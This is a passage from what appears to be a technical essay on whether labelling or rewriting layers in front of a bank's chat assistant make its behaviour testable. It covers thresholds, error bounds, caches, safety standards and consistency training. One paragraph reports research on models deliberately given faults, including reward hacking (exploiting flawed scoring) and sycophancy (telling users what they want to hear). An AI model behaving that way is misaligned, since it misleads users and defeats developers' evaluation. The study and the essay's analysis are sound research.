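| None | 92.1% | 58 | 48.3% |
| 0.3 | 63.5% | 40 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.5% | 23 | 76.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 13 | 78.3% |
| 0.9 | 12.7% | 8 | 100% |

A threshold of 0.5 raises the precision of accepted signatures from 48.3% to 76.9%, but the cache then skips nearly two-thirds of the questions.

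The paper seems to have swapped its precision figures for the 0.5 and 0.7 thresholds. No whole number of right answers out of 23 gives 76.9%, but 18 out of 23 gives 78.3%, and 10 out of 13 gives 76.9%. If so, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the cache ignore ten more signatures, of which eight were right and two were wrong, so the model's confidence didn't help tell good signatures from bad ones in that range.

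The 100% precision at the highest threshold is based on only eight signatures. If the true precision were 70%, all eight would still be right about 6% of the time. Statistical methods can provide a guarantee for a threshold, but they need far more than eight examples.

As an alternative, Bindschaedler wrote rules that reject common kinds of ambiguity, such as a relative date that the system can't resolve. The rules cut the number of wrong signatures from 30 to 9 and raised precision to 69.0%, but they also removed 8 correct signatures, and the system then bypassed the cache for 54% of the questions. The rules matched the kinds of ambiguity in the test, so they might catch fewer errors in questions from ordinary users.

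Combining the rules with a threshold did not clearly help. The most cautious combination used all the rules and a threshold of 0.7, with 71.4% precision at 22.2% coverage. That coverage is slightly higher than with the same threshold alone, which can't be right if both figures come from the same run, because an extra rule can only remove signatures. Differences of one or two questions in these results probably don't mean much.

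A cache loses little by abstaining, and doing so keeps a misread question from retrieving somebody else's result. But some component still has to interpret the English before the database can run a query, and that component could make the same mistake.

### Two requests in one message, or none on the list

"Freeze my card and send me a new one" contains two requests. A router that returns one label has to choose between FREEZE_CARD and REPLACE_CARD. If the main model receives only the label, the other request is lost, and validation doesn't catch the error because the label is on the list. A model that writes guided phrases could produce "request card freeze and replacement", but the developers may not have written a flow for it.

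In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, Kowalczyk examined conversation logs from a system that answered questions from GOV.UK content and found that, when it answered straight away, it could misinterpret what people needed and could not handle multiple requests. Only 6 of Bindschaedler's 15 questions about several figures were handled correctly, even though a signature can hold more than one measure.

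The bank could let the router return several labels, or let the layer produce a list of commands. That works when a message asks for both a freeze and a replacement. It fails for "Freeze my card once the hotel payment has gone through" if the record has no field for a condition. The layer might produce a valid command to freeze the card immediately, and the hotel payment would fail. The schema needs either a way to express conditions or an instruction for the layer to abstain when a message contains one.

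Some messages match no intent on the list. If a customer writes "The cash machine swallowed my card" and the router has no OTHER label, it has to pick the closest label, perhaps REPLACE_CARD. The bank then sends a new card to a customer who may only have wanted to know whether the branch could return the old one. With an OTHER label, the product can pass the original message to the main model or a staff member.

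OTHER is different from abstention. The message about the swallowed card clearly belongs outside the list, whereas "Do something about my card" could belong to several classes on it. The first message should go to a more general component, and for the second, the customer should be asked what they want. A router that labels both OTHER makes it harder for the product to respond well to either.

Even a carefully designed schema can leave out a large share of requests. Of the 99 query templates in one standard database test, only 14 fit Bindschaedler's signature. The system sent the rest directly to the database. This was safe because ordinary code could recognize the SQL features that the signature didn't support. English has no such features for code to check, so a language model has to judge whether a customer's message fits the list.

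The bank's staff can read a sample of the messages under OTHER and add labels for common requests they missed. They should also read samples from the existing labels, because the message about the swallowed card might be under REPLACE_CARD, where it would look like an ordinary, correctly routed request.

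## What the layer adds to evidence from testing

A tester who tries one message from an intended class has no guarantee that the main model will handle the others the same way. An input layer seems to supply one. If every request to freeze a card reaches the main model as FREEZE_CARD, the model has only one input to get right. The argument has four premises:

1. One behaviour is right for every request in the class.
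2. The layer gives every request in the class the form meant for that class.
3. The main model's behaviour depends only on the form.
4. Tests or a review have shown that the behaviour on that form is acceptable.

It follows that the product behaves acceptably for the whole class.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain why testers of ordinary software can rarely establish the uniformity hypothesis. A tester could make it true by grouping inputs by both the correct output and the program's actual output. One test per group would then prove the program correct, but finding all the groups would require already knowing the program's mistakes. In their example, a program that classifies triangles correctly prints "equilateral" for one triangle, but the tester still doesn't know whether it also prints "equilateral" for some triangle that is only isosceles.

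A layer that outputs labels gives the bank half of this grouping. The bank can record every message labeled FREEZE_CARD, and if the main model sees only the label, its input is the same for all of them. But neither the record nor a successful test on one of the messages shows which of those customers wanted something else.

### How well the premises hold

A class can be too broad for one behaviour to suit every message in it, as the case of the customer whose ex demanded the PIN shows, so the result depends on how the bank drew its classes. If the layer has to interpret ordinary language, it will also sometimes fail to give a message the form for its class.

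The main model's behaviour depends only on the form if nothing else in its input varies. Many products deliberately give the model more than the form. Ryt Bank and GOV.UK Chat, for example, pass on the user's own words. If FREEZE_CARD triggers the freeze directly and the main model reads the original message only to write the reply, the argument still applies to the freeze.

Two customers whose latest messages both became FREEZE_CARD may still produce different inputs, because a chat product usually also sends the main model the earlier messages, which may still be in their original wording. The bank could replace those with labels too, but with 50 labels, a conversation of three messages has 50³ = 125,000 possible sequences, far too many to review by hand. The tests also have to cover differences in account data, since a customer with two cards may need a follow-up question that a customer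 with one card doesn't.

With random sampling, the model can respond differently to the same input, so the bank can claim at most that the *probability* of each response depends only on the form. One successful test is weak evidence about that probability, because a model that mishandles FREEZE_CARD in 1% of runs will still pass a single test 99% of the time. It takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A fixed function call and a stored reply avoid this problem.

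The last premise, that somebody has checked the model's behaviour on the form, is realistic only for a closed list of forms. A rewriter can produce a sentence that nobody has tested, and the main model may respond to it differently than it does to similar sentences.

### A bound on the failure rate

Since the premises hold only approximately, the bank needs numbers. Let r be the share of requests that get a wrong form, and let m be the failure rate among requests that get the right one. Every failure involves either a wrong form or a right form, so:

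P(failure) = P(wrong form and failure) + P(right form and failure)

The probability of a wrong form and a failure can't exceed r, the probability of a wrong form. The probability of a right form and a failure is (1 − r) × m, which can't exceed m. Therefore:

P(failure) ≤ r + m

This assumes that one behaviour is right for the whole class. Neither r nor m includes failures caused by defining the class too broadly.

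The bank can estimate r by checking the layer's output, and m by giving the main model correct forms. If the main model also receives the original message or the conversation, the tests must include those too, or they will measure a different m from the one customers experience.

Suppose the bank tests each part 3,000 times on a random sample of ordinary use and finds no failures. If a part's true failure rate were p, the probability of 3,000 successes in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so 0.001 is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives:

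r + m ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002

Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%, so the confidence in the sum is at least 90%.

Now suppose the bank runs the same 6,000 tests end to end, sending customers' messages through the complete product and judging the final result. With no failures, the bound is about 3/6,000 = 0.0005 at 95% confidence and 0.00038 at 90%. Splitting the system therefore gives a bound about five times as high from the same number of tests.

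Hamlet and Taylor found something similar when testers split a program's inputs into classes, and called it a "divide and founder" strategy. In their model, a tester who wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden failure anywhere in 20 classes has to get the chance in each class down to about 1 in 20,000. They considered that model more questionable than their analysis of ordinary failure rates, but the same difficulty arises here. The allowance for the whole system has to cover every part, so each part needs a stricter bound than the whole.

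End-to-end tests also catch failures that separate tests miss. A tester who compares the final reply with the customer's original message can notice that the reply ignores a threat, but one who gives the main model only the label FREEZE_CARD can't, because the label leaves the threat out.

Neither approach can establish a low failure rate with a small set of tests. Hamlet and Taylor calculated that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses takes about 4.6 million successful tests on typical inputs. A bank that tests one message for each of its labels has a useful check for obvious mistakes but learns little about its average failure rate.

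### Where splitting helps

The bank can test the two parts differently. Suppose it has 50 labels, and each leads to a fixed function call and a reply that staff wrote in advance. Staff can read all 50 replies, and programmers can test all 50 calls. If they do this well, m is close to zero without random sampling, and the bank can use all 6,000 tests on the layer. If none of those tests produces a wrong label, the bound on r is 0.0005, which matches the end-to-end result.

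Labels are also quicker to check than conversations. If, for illustration, a conversation takes two minutes to judge and a label takes ten seconds, 200 hours of work covers 6,000 conversations or 72,000 labels. Finding no errors among 72,000 labels would bound r at about 0.00004, less than a tenth of the end-to-end figure. The people checking also make mistakes, and if they overlook half of the wrong labels, the bound doubles. They may overlook even more when a message is ambiguous and they make the same wrong guess as the layer.

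A structured command can have too many combinations of values for anyone to review them all. But once the layer has produced the command, ordinary code handles it, so testers can use equivalence partitioning on end dates and payment amounts, as they could with Ryt Bank's transfer rule.

A rewriter has none of these advantages, because its possible outputs are unlimited and checking one means comparing the meaning of two texts. The main model then has to interpret the new text, so m doesn't go to zero either. A bank that uses a rewriter should do most of its testing end to end. The rewriter may still improve the product, but it does little to strengthen the evidence.

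### Retesting after a change

If the bank replaces its main model but keeps the layer, the old estimate of r remains valid as long as customers' requests haven't changed. The bank only needs to retest the new model's behaviour on each form. If it changes the layer but keeps the labels and their meanings, it can keep its review of the 50 replies. Changing the list of labels affects both parts. For example, if the bank adds a label for reporting theft, the layer may give it to messages that used to get FREEZE_CARD.

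Guidance on functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protections such as emergency stops, supports keeping a system's parts separate. The main source is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards organizations ISO and IEC, usually known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to TR 5469, engineers usually design protections in ordinary software so that they don't interfere with each other, which lets engineers verify each one separately. They can't do this with protections built into a model through training data, because data added to reduce one risk can affect how the model handles another.

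When the layer changes, the bank can reuse its file of messages and correct labels. Software compares the new labels with the correct ones, so nobody has to judge the messages again. Hamlet and Taylor use the term "oracle" for a means of deciding whether a result is right, and they regard large-scale random testing as impractical without an automatic one. The label file serves as an oracle for the layer. Free-text replies have no equally simple oracle, because a new main model may write a different reply that is just as good.

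The bank can also run the old and new layers on messages that nobody has labelled, and have staff read only the messages on which the two disagree. TR 5469 recommends comparing versions of a system in this way, which it calls back-to-back testing. If the new layer gets a message wrong, either the old layer made the same mistake or the two layers disagree. So:

r(new) ≤ r(old) + P(the layers disagree and the new one is wrong)

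Suppose the old and new layers disagree on 400 of 100,000 messages, and the new one is wrong on 30 of those. The new layer's error rate is then at most about 0.0003 higher than the old layer's, with some uncertainty because 30 is a small number of errors. Staff only have to read the 400 messages to learn this, but they won't find the mistakes that both layers make, and two layers that learned from the same examples probably share many of them.

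Passing the old tests again is weaker evidence than it looks. If staff find that the layer mislabels the message about the swallowed card, they will probably correct it and add the message to the test file. The test should then pass, but mostly because they fixed that particular mistake. Hamlet and Taylor were especially suspicious of retesting that covers every class and finds no failures, because tests that exposed old faults have no special power to find new ones. The bank therefore needs to test some new messages after each important change to the software. It also needs to do this when the software hasn't changed, since a new kind of fraud or card can change what customers ask.

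### Rare requests

The layer can do well on average and still get one class of request wrong every time. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 reports that a card's owner has died. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no such reports. If the layer mislabels all of them, this adds 0.0001 to r, which is well within the bound of 0.001. A bank that receives five million requests a year would then give the wrong response to 500 reports of a death.

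To be 95% confident that the layer mislabels fewer than 1% of these reports, the bank needs to test it on about 300 of them and find no errors. A random sample would need about three million requests to include that many. So the bank has to collect them deliberately, for instance by searching old chat logs or asking the staff who handle bereavements to write some.

Making this claim about every class at once takes more tests. With 50 classes and 95% confidence in each, two or three of the bounds could easily be wrong. For 95% confidence in all 50 together, the bank needs about 690 error-free tests per class, or about 34,000 in total. Running that many tests would be very expensive with complete conversations, but it is feasible with labels.

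Hamlet and Taylor's criticism of partition testing doesn't apply to this use of classes. In their simulations of typical classes, spreading tests evenly across them found only slightly more failures than random testing. In one case from earlier research, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 classes. Classes helped much more when they let testers concentrate on inputs that were likely to fail. Hamlet and Taylor also thought that dividing the inputs was the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in a random sample. They proposed extra tests for code that had a history of failures, was changed late or made its programmer uneasy. The bank could similarly concentrate on labels it added just before launch, or on pairs the layer has confused before, such as freezing and cancelling.

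According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469, testers should include events with a low probability and a high impact more often than they occur in reality, in proportion to the risk. The bank then has to undo this weighting when it calculates the average. If sᵢ is a class's share of real requests and rᵢ is its error rate:

r = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

Suppose the test contains 3,000 ordinary requests with no errors and 300 reports of a death with 30 errors. The raw error rate is 30/3,300, or about 0.9%. But reports of a death make up only 0.01% of real requests, so their 10% error rate adds only 0.01% × 10% = 0.001% to the average error rate in real use. Both the 10% and the 0.001% matter, because the low average hides the fact that one in ten bereaved families gets the wrong response.

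The tests also need variety. TR 5469 asks whether the test data covers all reasonable variations of a dangerous situation, and whether the results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. Three hundred messages that differ only in the name of the person who died would do little to answer either question. The tests should include both "My mum passed away on Tuesday" and "the account holder is deceased", along with messages that never mention death directly, such as "I'm the executor and need to stop her card."

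Even a perfect score on these tests doesn't show that the label is reliable. If the layer wrongly gives the label to 1 in 5,000 of all other requests, it will make that mistake twice as often as it receives a real report of a death. The label will then be wrong on two-thirds of the messages that get it, and the bank may lock the accounts of living customers. Targeted tests miss this problem because they measure recall, not precision. To find it, staff have to read a sample of the messages that got the label in ordinary use.

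### What safety standards recommend around a model

TR 5469 deals mainly with physical harm from machines, and the bank has no obligation to follow it. But its writers faced the similar problem of making a system dependable when it contains a model that nobody can fully verify. They prefer an architecture that can tolerate a failure to relying on a better model alone. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on a late draft, summarize three designs:

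| Design | How it works | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Back-up | A simpler function takes over when a detector finds a problem | The app shows a menu with a "Freeze card" button |
| Supervision | Fixed limits restrict what the model can do | The assistant can't cancel a card until the customer confirms |
| Redundancy | Several models produce outputs, and the system combines them or takes a vote | Two separately trained classifiers have to agree on the label |

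Each of these designs limits the damage when a model is wrong, but none replaces the model's input with a standard form. A layer that rewrites or labels requests is therefore not one of the recommended safety designs, although the bank could put any of them around the layer. The back-up function in TR 5469 uses no AI. The detector may use AI, but its designers then have to consider how independent it is from the model it monitors, because two classifiers trained on the same examples could give the same wrong label.

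TR 5469 comes closest to discussing an input layer when it covers data preparation. It describes removing impossible input patterns as a sensible precaution, but warns that simplifying a model's input with techniques such as clustering risks permanently discarding useful information. The warning concerns numerical data, but a label that leaves out an ex's threat against a customer discards useful information in the same way.

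*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that a separate monitor is appealing because it limits the parts of a system that need to be highly trusted. Engineers may not be able to show that a complicated sensor always works, but they may be able to show that a simple monitor will detect when the sensor fails. A rewriter doesn't reduce the need for trust in this way. A monitor doesn't change the main model's input, so the model may still behave correctly when the monitor misses a problem. But if a rewriter turns "freeze" into "cancel", the main model will probably carry out the wrong request, so the bank has to trust the rewriter as well as the main model.

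ISO/IEC also classifies uses of AI by how much they can affect safety. At level A1, an AI system can make automated decisions within a safety-related system. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function because the designers have separated the two. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system at level D. A model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent emergency shutdown uses conventional logic. A layer whose label can trigger a card freeze or cancellation is much closer to A1. A separate freeze button would give customers another way to stop payments, but it wouldn't prevent the layer from cancelling a card by mistake.

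TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the joint group developing it combines specialists in AI and functional safety. Part 1 covers requirements, including those for architectures and for non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on a draft of it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

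### Has the difficulty only moved?

A sceptic could object that the layer only moves the original problem from the main model to itself. If both are language models of similar ability, the same messages will probably be difficult for both.

The layer can also make the product worse. If the main model alone mishandles 1 request in 1,000 and the layer mislabels 1 in 500, adding the layer could double the failure rate even if the main model responds correctly to every label.

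Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, answer a similar objection to their own proposal to train language models to respond consistently to related inputs. They acknowledge that this could seem to be "merely relocating the core difficulty", since somebody has to define which responses should match and collect the inputs to compare. They reply that judging whether two responses agree is easier than writing a consistent response from scratch, and that current models can do much of the judging.

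The best defence of an input layer is that its mistakes are easier to find than the main model's. Choosing one of 50 labels is a narrower task than holding a conversation and calling the right functions. Staff can check the choice in seconds, and the layer can abstain if no label clearly fits. The bank can also see how often each label occurs and which ones the layer confuses. If the main model misunderstands a message but replies fluently, someone may have to read the whole exchange to find out what went wrong.

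I find this convincing for a closed list, up to a point.

The narrower output makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make the customer's message easier to understand. "Do something about my card" is as ambiguous with 50 labels as with none. The objection mostly holds for a rewriter, whose output is as open-ended as the text it receives and takes nearly as much effort to check.

The bank can test separately whether the layer also reduces failures by running the same requests with and without it. Only the requests whose outcomes differ between the two runs matter. Suppose the layer fixes 40 failures among 6,000 requests and causes 25 new ones. If the layer really made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the bank would need more tests before crediting the layer with an improvement. It should also read the 25 new failures, since a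 few wrongly cancelled cards could do more harm than 40 better answers about opening hours do good.

### Training the main model to be consistent

Training for consistency avoids the need for a separate layer. Pres and colleagues argue that developers usually train a model on one response at a time, so the training doesn't directly penalize it for treating two versions of a request differently. For rewordings, they want the model f to satisfy:

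f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a message and g(x) is a version of it with a change that shouldn't matter. A scoring function φ compares the two responses and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. One way to use it is to train the model to maximize:

ordinary training score + λ × average φ

If 8% of the pairs conflict, the average φ is −0.08. λ sets the weight of consistency relative to the ordinary goal of giving good responses. That goal is still necessary because a model that refused every request would be perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues warn about this kind of solution, but leave open when consistency training makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

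Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, tested a way to train a model to answer consistently without giving it the correct answers. The model answers several versions of the same prompt. If more than half of the answers agree, training pushes the model towards the majority answer for every version. If there is no majority, the method skips the example. Across 11 datasets with 4–15 prompt versions each, agreement rose by 11.62% on average. A combined measure of precision and recall rose by 8.94%, which suggests that the majority answer was usually correct. But when the majority is wrong, the model learns to give the same wrong answer to every version.

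When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. It didn't rise in the other 16, so a bank couldn't assume that training on requests to freeze a card would also make the assistant more consistent about disputed payments.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that researchers had deliberately given various faults. Consistency training reduced some of them, including reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it. It made others worse, especially sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A model can be sycophantic across many wordings of a prompt, so training it to respond consistently can strengthen the habit. Deliberately created faults may behave differently from ones that arise naturally, and language models did much of the judging. Still,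 the advice to check for harmful behaviour after training as well as before is reasonable, because checking again takes little effort compared with the harm a missed fault could do.

Consistency training keeps more information than an input layer does. The main model still reads the whole message, so it can respond to a threat that no label covers, and no separate component can pass it the wrong request. But the training doesn't guarantee that behaviour depends only on a form, so the bank still has no short list of inputs to review. After each round of training, the bank must retest the whole model, including behaviour the training wasn't meant to change.

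The bank can combine the two approaches by training the layer for consistency. Hejabi and colleagues worked with classification tasks, so their method is better suited to a classifier, which picks labels, than to a main model, which writes replies. The bank may also be able to train a small classifier itself, even if it rents its main model from another company.

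## Detecting a wrong rewrite before it is used

A format check can't detect a form that is valid but wrong, so the bank needs another sign that the layer may have misinterpreted a customer's message. Using the layer's own confidence takes the least computation. Checking with a second model takes more, and it helps only if that model makes different mistakes.

### Confidence thresholds

A classifier normally scores every label and outputs the one with the highest score. To make it abstain when its prediction is uncertain, developers set a threshold and accept the top label only if its score reaches that threshold.

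In a February 2026 study of caching for assistants, Basu measured how much this reduces coverage. The classifier was SetFit, which needs few labelled examples, and Basu trained it on eight per class. SetFit adjusts a small embedding model so that messages from the same class end up close together, then learns to assign labels from the embeddings. The easier test used 1,102 English requests in eight classes from MASSIVE, a public Amazon dataset. The harder one used 280 requests in 20 broad classes from NyayaBench v2, Basu's own collection of realistic requests to voice assistants, smart-home devices and similar products.

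| Test set | Minimum score | Coverage | Requests accepted | Accuracy on accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE | None | 100% | 1,102 | 92.4% |
| MASSIVE | 0.25 | 88.0% | 970 | 95.4% |
| MASSIVE | 0.35 | 58.5% | 645 | 98.6% |
| MASSIVE | 0.60 | 3.4% | 37 | 100% |
| NyayaBench v2 | None | 100% | 280 | 55.7% |
| NyayaBench v2 | 0.15 | 42.5% | 119 | 69.7% |
| NyayaBench v2 | 0.20 | 16.4% | 46 | 84.8% |
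| NyayaBench v2 | 0.30 | 3.2% | 9 | 100% |

On MASSIVE, a threshold of 0.25 made the classifier skip 132 requests. It had labelled about 39 of these wrongly and 93 correctly, so most of the abstentions were unnecessary. On NyayaBench v2, the classifier stopped making errors only when it accepted 9 of the 280 requests, which are too few for the perfect score to be strong evidence of reliability.

More training data helped far more than a stricter threshold. A larger classifier trained on 4,283 MASSIVE examples reached 98.2% accuracy while accepting 97.9% of requests. SetFit reached about the same accuracy only by skipping two-fifths of them. A bank with thousands of labelled messages should probably train a better classifier before spending much time tuning thresholds.

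Like the confidence scores in Bindschaedler's test, these scores aren't probabilities. The results on MASSIVE suggest that the classifier is underconfident, although Basu describes it as overconfident. Only 3.4% of requests scored above 0.60, but the classifier labelled 92.4% of all requests correctly. A team that treated the scores as probabilities and required 0.9 would reject nearly every request. Rescaling the scores using labelled examples can correct the underconfidence, but it doesn't change which requests score highest, so it can't help separate correct labels from wrong ones.

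Basu's evidence has other limits. Basu alone assigned the labels in NyayaBench v2 and grouped them into the 20 classes, so we don't know how often another annotator would have disagreed. The study also didn't run an assistant that acted on the labels. On BANKING77, a public set of messages with 77 banking intents, SetFit got only 77.9% right without abstaining, because intents such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" are very similar. Its accuracy was 40–50% on messages that combine words from two intents. For example, it labelled "Send the weather report to John" as a request to look up the weather. A threshold catches such a mistake only if the wrong label gets a low score.

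### Putting a bound on the errors

A threshold that does well on a test set may do worse later, because test results are partly luck. Basu uses a rule that adds a margin for this. Suppose the bank has n labelled messages for calibration and K candidate thresholds. For each threshold t, it counts the messages that the layer would accept with a wrong label, and divides by n to get the observed error R(t). It then picks the lowest threshold for which:

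R(t) + C ≤ α

Here α is the highest error rate the bank will tolerate, and C is the correction:

C = √(ln(K/δ) / (2n))

The bank chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that the guarantee fails because the n messages were unrepresentative. K appears in the formula because a team that tries 20 thresholds has 20 chances to be misled by a lucky result.

With 1,000 messages, 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05:

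C = √(ln(20/0.05) / 2,000) = √(5.99/2,000) ≈ 0.055

The correction is therefore about 5.5 percentage points. If the bank tolerates 10% errors, it can use a threshold that lets through at most 45 wrong labels among the 1,000 messages. If it tolerates 5%, no threshold qualifies, even one with no observed errors. Reducing the correction to one percentage point would take about 30,000 labelled messages.

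The bank can get a tighter bound by testing the strictest threshold first and loosening it one step at a time until one fails. The formula then no longer needs K, and the correction in this example falls to 3.9 points. On MASSIVE, with 549 calibration messages and a 10% target, this change raised coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%. The formula above also gives a much looser bound than necessary when errors are rare. If a threshold lets through no errors in 1,000 messages, the earlier calculation for error-free tests gives a bound of about 0.6%, even with an allowance for trying 20 thresholds.

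On NyayaBench v2, Basu had only 134 calibration messages. The basic correction was 16.1 points, which exceeds the 10% target, so no threshold could qualify. Loosening the threshold step by step gave 3.4% coverage, and a method that also used evidence from MASSIVE gave 14.4%.

These guarantees are weaker than they may sound, because R(t) is a share of all requests, including those the layer declined. With 14.4% coverage, a 10% limit on all requests would allow up to 0.10/0.144, or 69%, of the accepted ones to be wrong. The actual error rate among accepted requests was much lower (about 15% at the same threshold in the earlier test), but the guarantee doesn't rule out a higher one. On MASSIVE, the classifier already met the 10% target without abstaining. For a command that cancels cards, the bank should instead bound the share of *accepted* cancellations that are wrong, which requires enough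 labelled cancellations to measure that share.

The rule also assumes that the calibration messages and future messages are random draws from the same mix of requests. This fails when customers start asking for different things. If the bank launches virtual cards, for example, customers may write "delete my card" when they want a new card number, and the classifier may confidently label this as a request to close the account. The old calibration messages contain no such requests, so developers can't use them to detect the problem. Basu also tested corrections that allow for limited change, but these lower coverage and require developers to guess in advance how large the change will be.

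### What caches show about such guarantees

Semantic caches let researchers test error guarantees on many more requests. A semantic cache treats a new request as the same as an earlier one, and reuses the stored answer, when their embeddings are similar enough. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of over-merging. After seeing "buy 12 AAA batteries from Amazon", a semantic cache may match "buy a USB-C cable from Amazon" to it and send the shopping assistant to buy batteries again. When the cache calls the main model instead, software can compare the new answer with the stored one to check whether reusing it would have been a mistake.

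A fixed similarity threshold comes with no guarantee. Xin and Abouelseoud, in their November 2026 revision, found that a loose threshold led to wrong answers on 11.4% of chatbot prompts and 34.3% of web searches. vCache, a system from 2025, tries to do better by learning a separate rule for every stored answer. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. The cache finds the stored request most similar to the new one.
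2. It looks up that entry's history, which lists how similar earlier requests were and whether the stored answer would have been right for them.
3. It fits a curve to this history and makes a cautious estimate, w, of the probability that the stored answer is wrong for the new request.
4. If w is below the target error rate, it reuses the answer. Otherwise it reuses the answer with probability target/w, and the rest of the time it calls the main model and adds the result to the history.

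The probability of giving a wrong answer is then at most:

(target/w) × w = target

With a 1% target and w = 5%, the cache reuses the answer 20% of the time, and 20% × 5% = 1%. Like Basu's rule, this requires the mix of requests to stay the same. It also requires the curve to have the right shape.

The guarantee costs a lot of reuse. An entry needs at least four real observations before the cache can use it, and each one requires a call to the main model. Xin and Abouelseoud copied vCache's decision rule from its published code and ran it on three collections. Even with a generous 7% target, it answered very few requests from the cache:

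| Collection | Requests answered from the cache | Wrong answers as a share of all requests | Wrong answers as a share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LmArena (chatbot prompts) | 3.57% | 0.20% | 6% |
| SearchQueries (web searches) | 3.06% | 0.68% | 22% |
| Quora (questions from users) | 0.91% | 0.74% | 81% |

Every error rate in the third column is far below 7%. But the last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that most of the answers reused for Quora were wrong according to the dataset's labels. The cache met its target on Quora mainly because it reused almost no answers. Some of those labels are probably mistaken, as a check in the paper showed.

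*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026), also published in November, reached a similar conclusion with a separate reimplementation. With requests in random order, vCache made only 12–55% of the errors it was allowed, and 33–64% of its decisions involved entries with fewer than four observations. But it reused cached responses more often than in the other study, including for 16.4% of LmArena requests with a 1% error target. The two teams prepared and ordered the data differently. Xin and Abouelseoud also stored every request as a new entry, which may have left fewer observations per entry.

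Cui and colleagues' cache, Surplus, pools evidence from paraphrases of the same request and applies the target to the whole stream instead of to each request. It reused 40% more answers than vCache on the randomly ordered data and met its target in all 15 test settings. For a bank, however, a target for the whole stream brings back the problem of rare requests, such as reports of a death.

The same study shows that a fixed calibration can fail badly. It set a threshold on the first 10% of a stream and never updated it. When the stream's topics arrived one after another instead of mixed together, the error rate rose to between 11 and 13 times the 1% target.

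Surplus guards against this with random audits. Even when it is ready to reuse a stored answer, it sometimes calls the main model and checks whether the stored answer would have been wrong. If it audits 5% of such cases, each error it finds stands for about 19 in the other 95%. This estimate stays correct on average even if the mix of requests changes. The bank could audit accepted labels the same way, but people would have to judge them, because a customer's message doesn't come with a correct label.

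The value of a guarantee also depends on how it defines an error. vCache's bound limits how often the stored answer differs from the one the main model would generate now. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a similar cache on tasks where the main model was usually wrong, and 62–92% of the reused answers were wrong when checked against the reference answers. A bank that calibrates its layer against labels from another language model would have the same problem, because that model's mistakes would count as correct.

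### Using a model to judge the match

Similarity scores miss small differences that matter, so a developer might have another model read both texts. In a cache, this model judges whether a stored answer suits the new request. Xin and Abouelseoud calculated that a perfect judge would let a cache answer up to 20.6 percentage points more chatbot prompts and 27.9 points more web searches at the same error rate.

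A small ready-made model captured little of that gain, adding at most 3.1 points on the chatbot prompts and slightly worsening results on most of the web search tests. Two larger ready-made models were no better at ranking good matches above bad ones. Training the small model on labelled near misses from the same collection helped more, and it then beat a plain similarity threshold in all 18 tests across three collections. For the bank, this suggests that a few thousand labelled pairs like "freeze my card" and "cancel my card" may help more than a larger general-purpose model. But the models tested were small rankers, and a leading language model might do much better without such training.

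Training can also make the judge worse when requests change. In several years of customer-support messages to Comcast, a US telecoms company, the share of similar questions that could reuse an earlier answer rose from 1.0% in the training period to 5.2% later, and the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the shift partway through the later period. It raised no false alarm on messages to Amazon, where the share was stable.

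A judge also takes time. Xin and Abouelseoud measured about 33 milliseconds per check for their small model. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that having a language model check answers before users receive them would slow many requests and remove much of a cache's benefit. Its design runs the judge in the background, but its experiments used the benchmark's correct labels in place of the judge, so they don't show how a real one would perform. Checking in the background also wouldn't work for a card freeze, because the bank has to know whether the rewrite is right before it acts.

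### How a rewrite can hide a changed meaning

Wrong rewrites are hard to detect by comparison with the original, because good rewrites also change many words. The judge has to pick out any change that alters the meaning.

In November 2026, Kaliutau tested whether models notice when a rewrite changes a passage's meaning, in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. The study took passages on 80 topics and changed how certain, frequent or precise one claim was in each. For example, "roughly 1.5 percent water" became "exactly 1.5 percent". In one version, the rest of the passage stayed the same. In the other, a language model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the original meaning, and they should have rejected both.

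Finally, the judges saw the reworded passages again with a short checklist. It told them to check facts, qualifications, negation, possibility and necessity, frequency, scope and causal claims. The table gives the number of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved:

| Judge | Only the change | Change inside a broader rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
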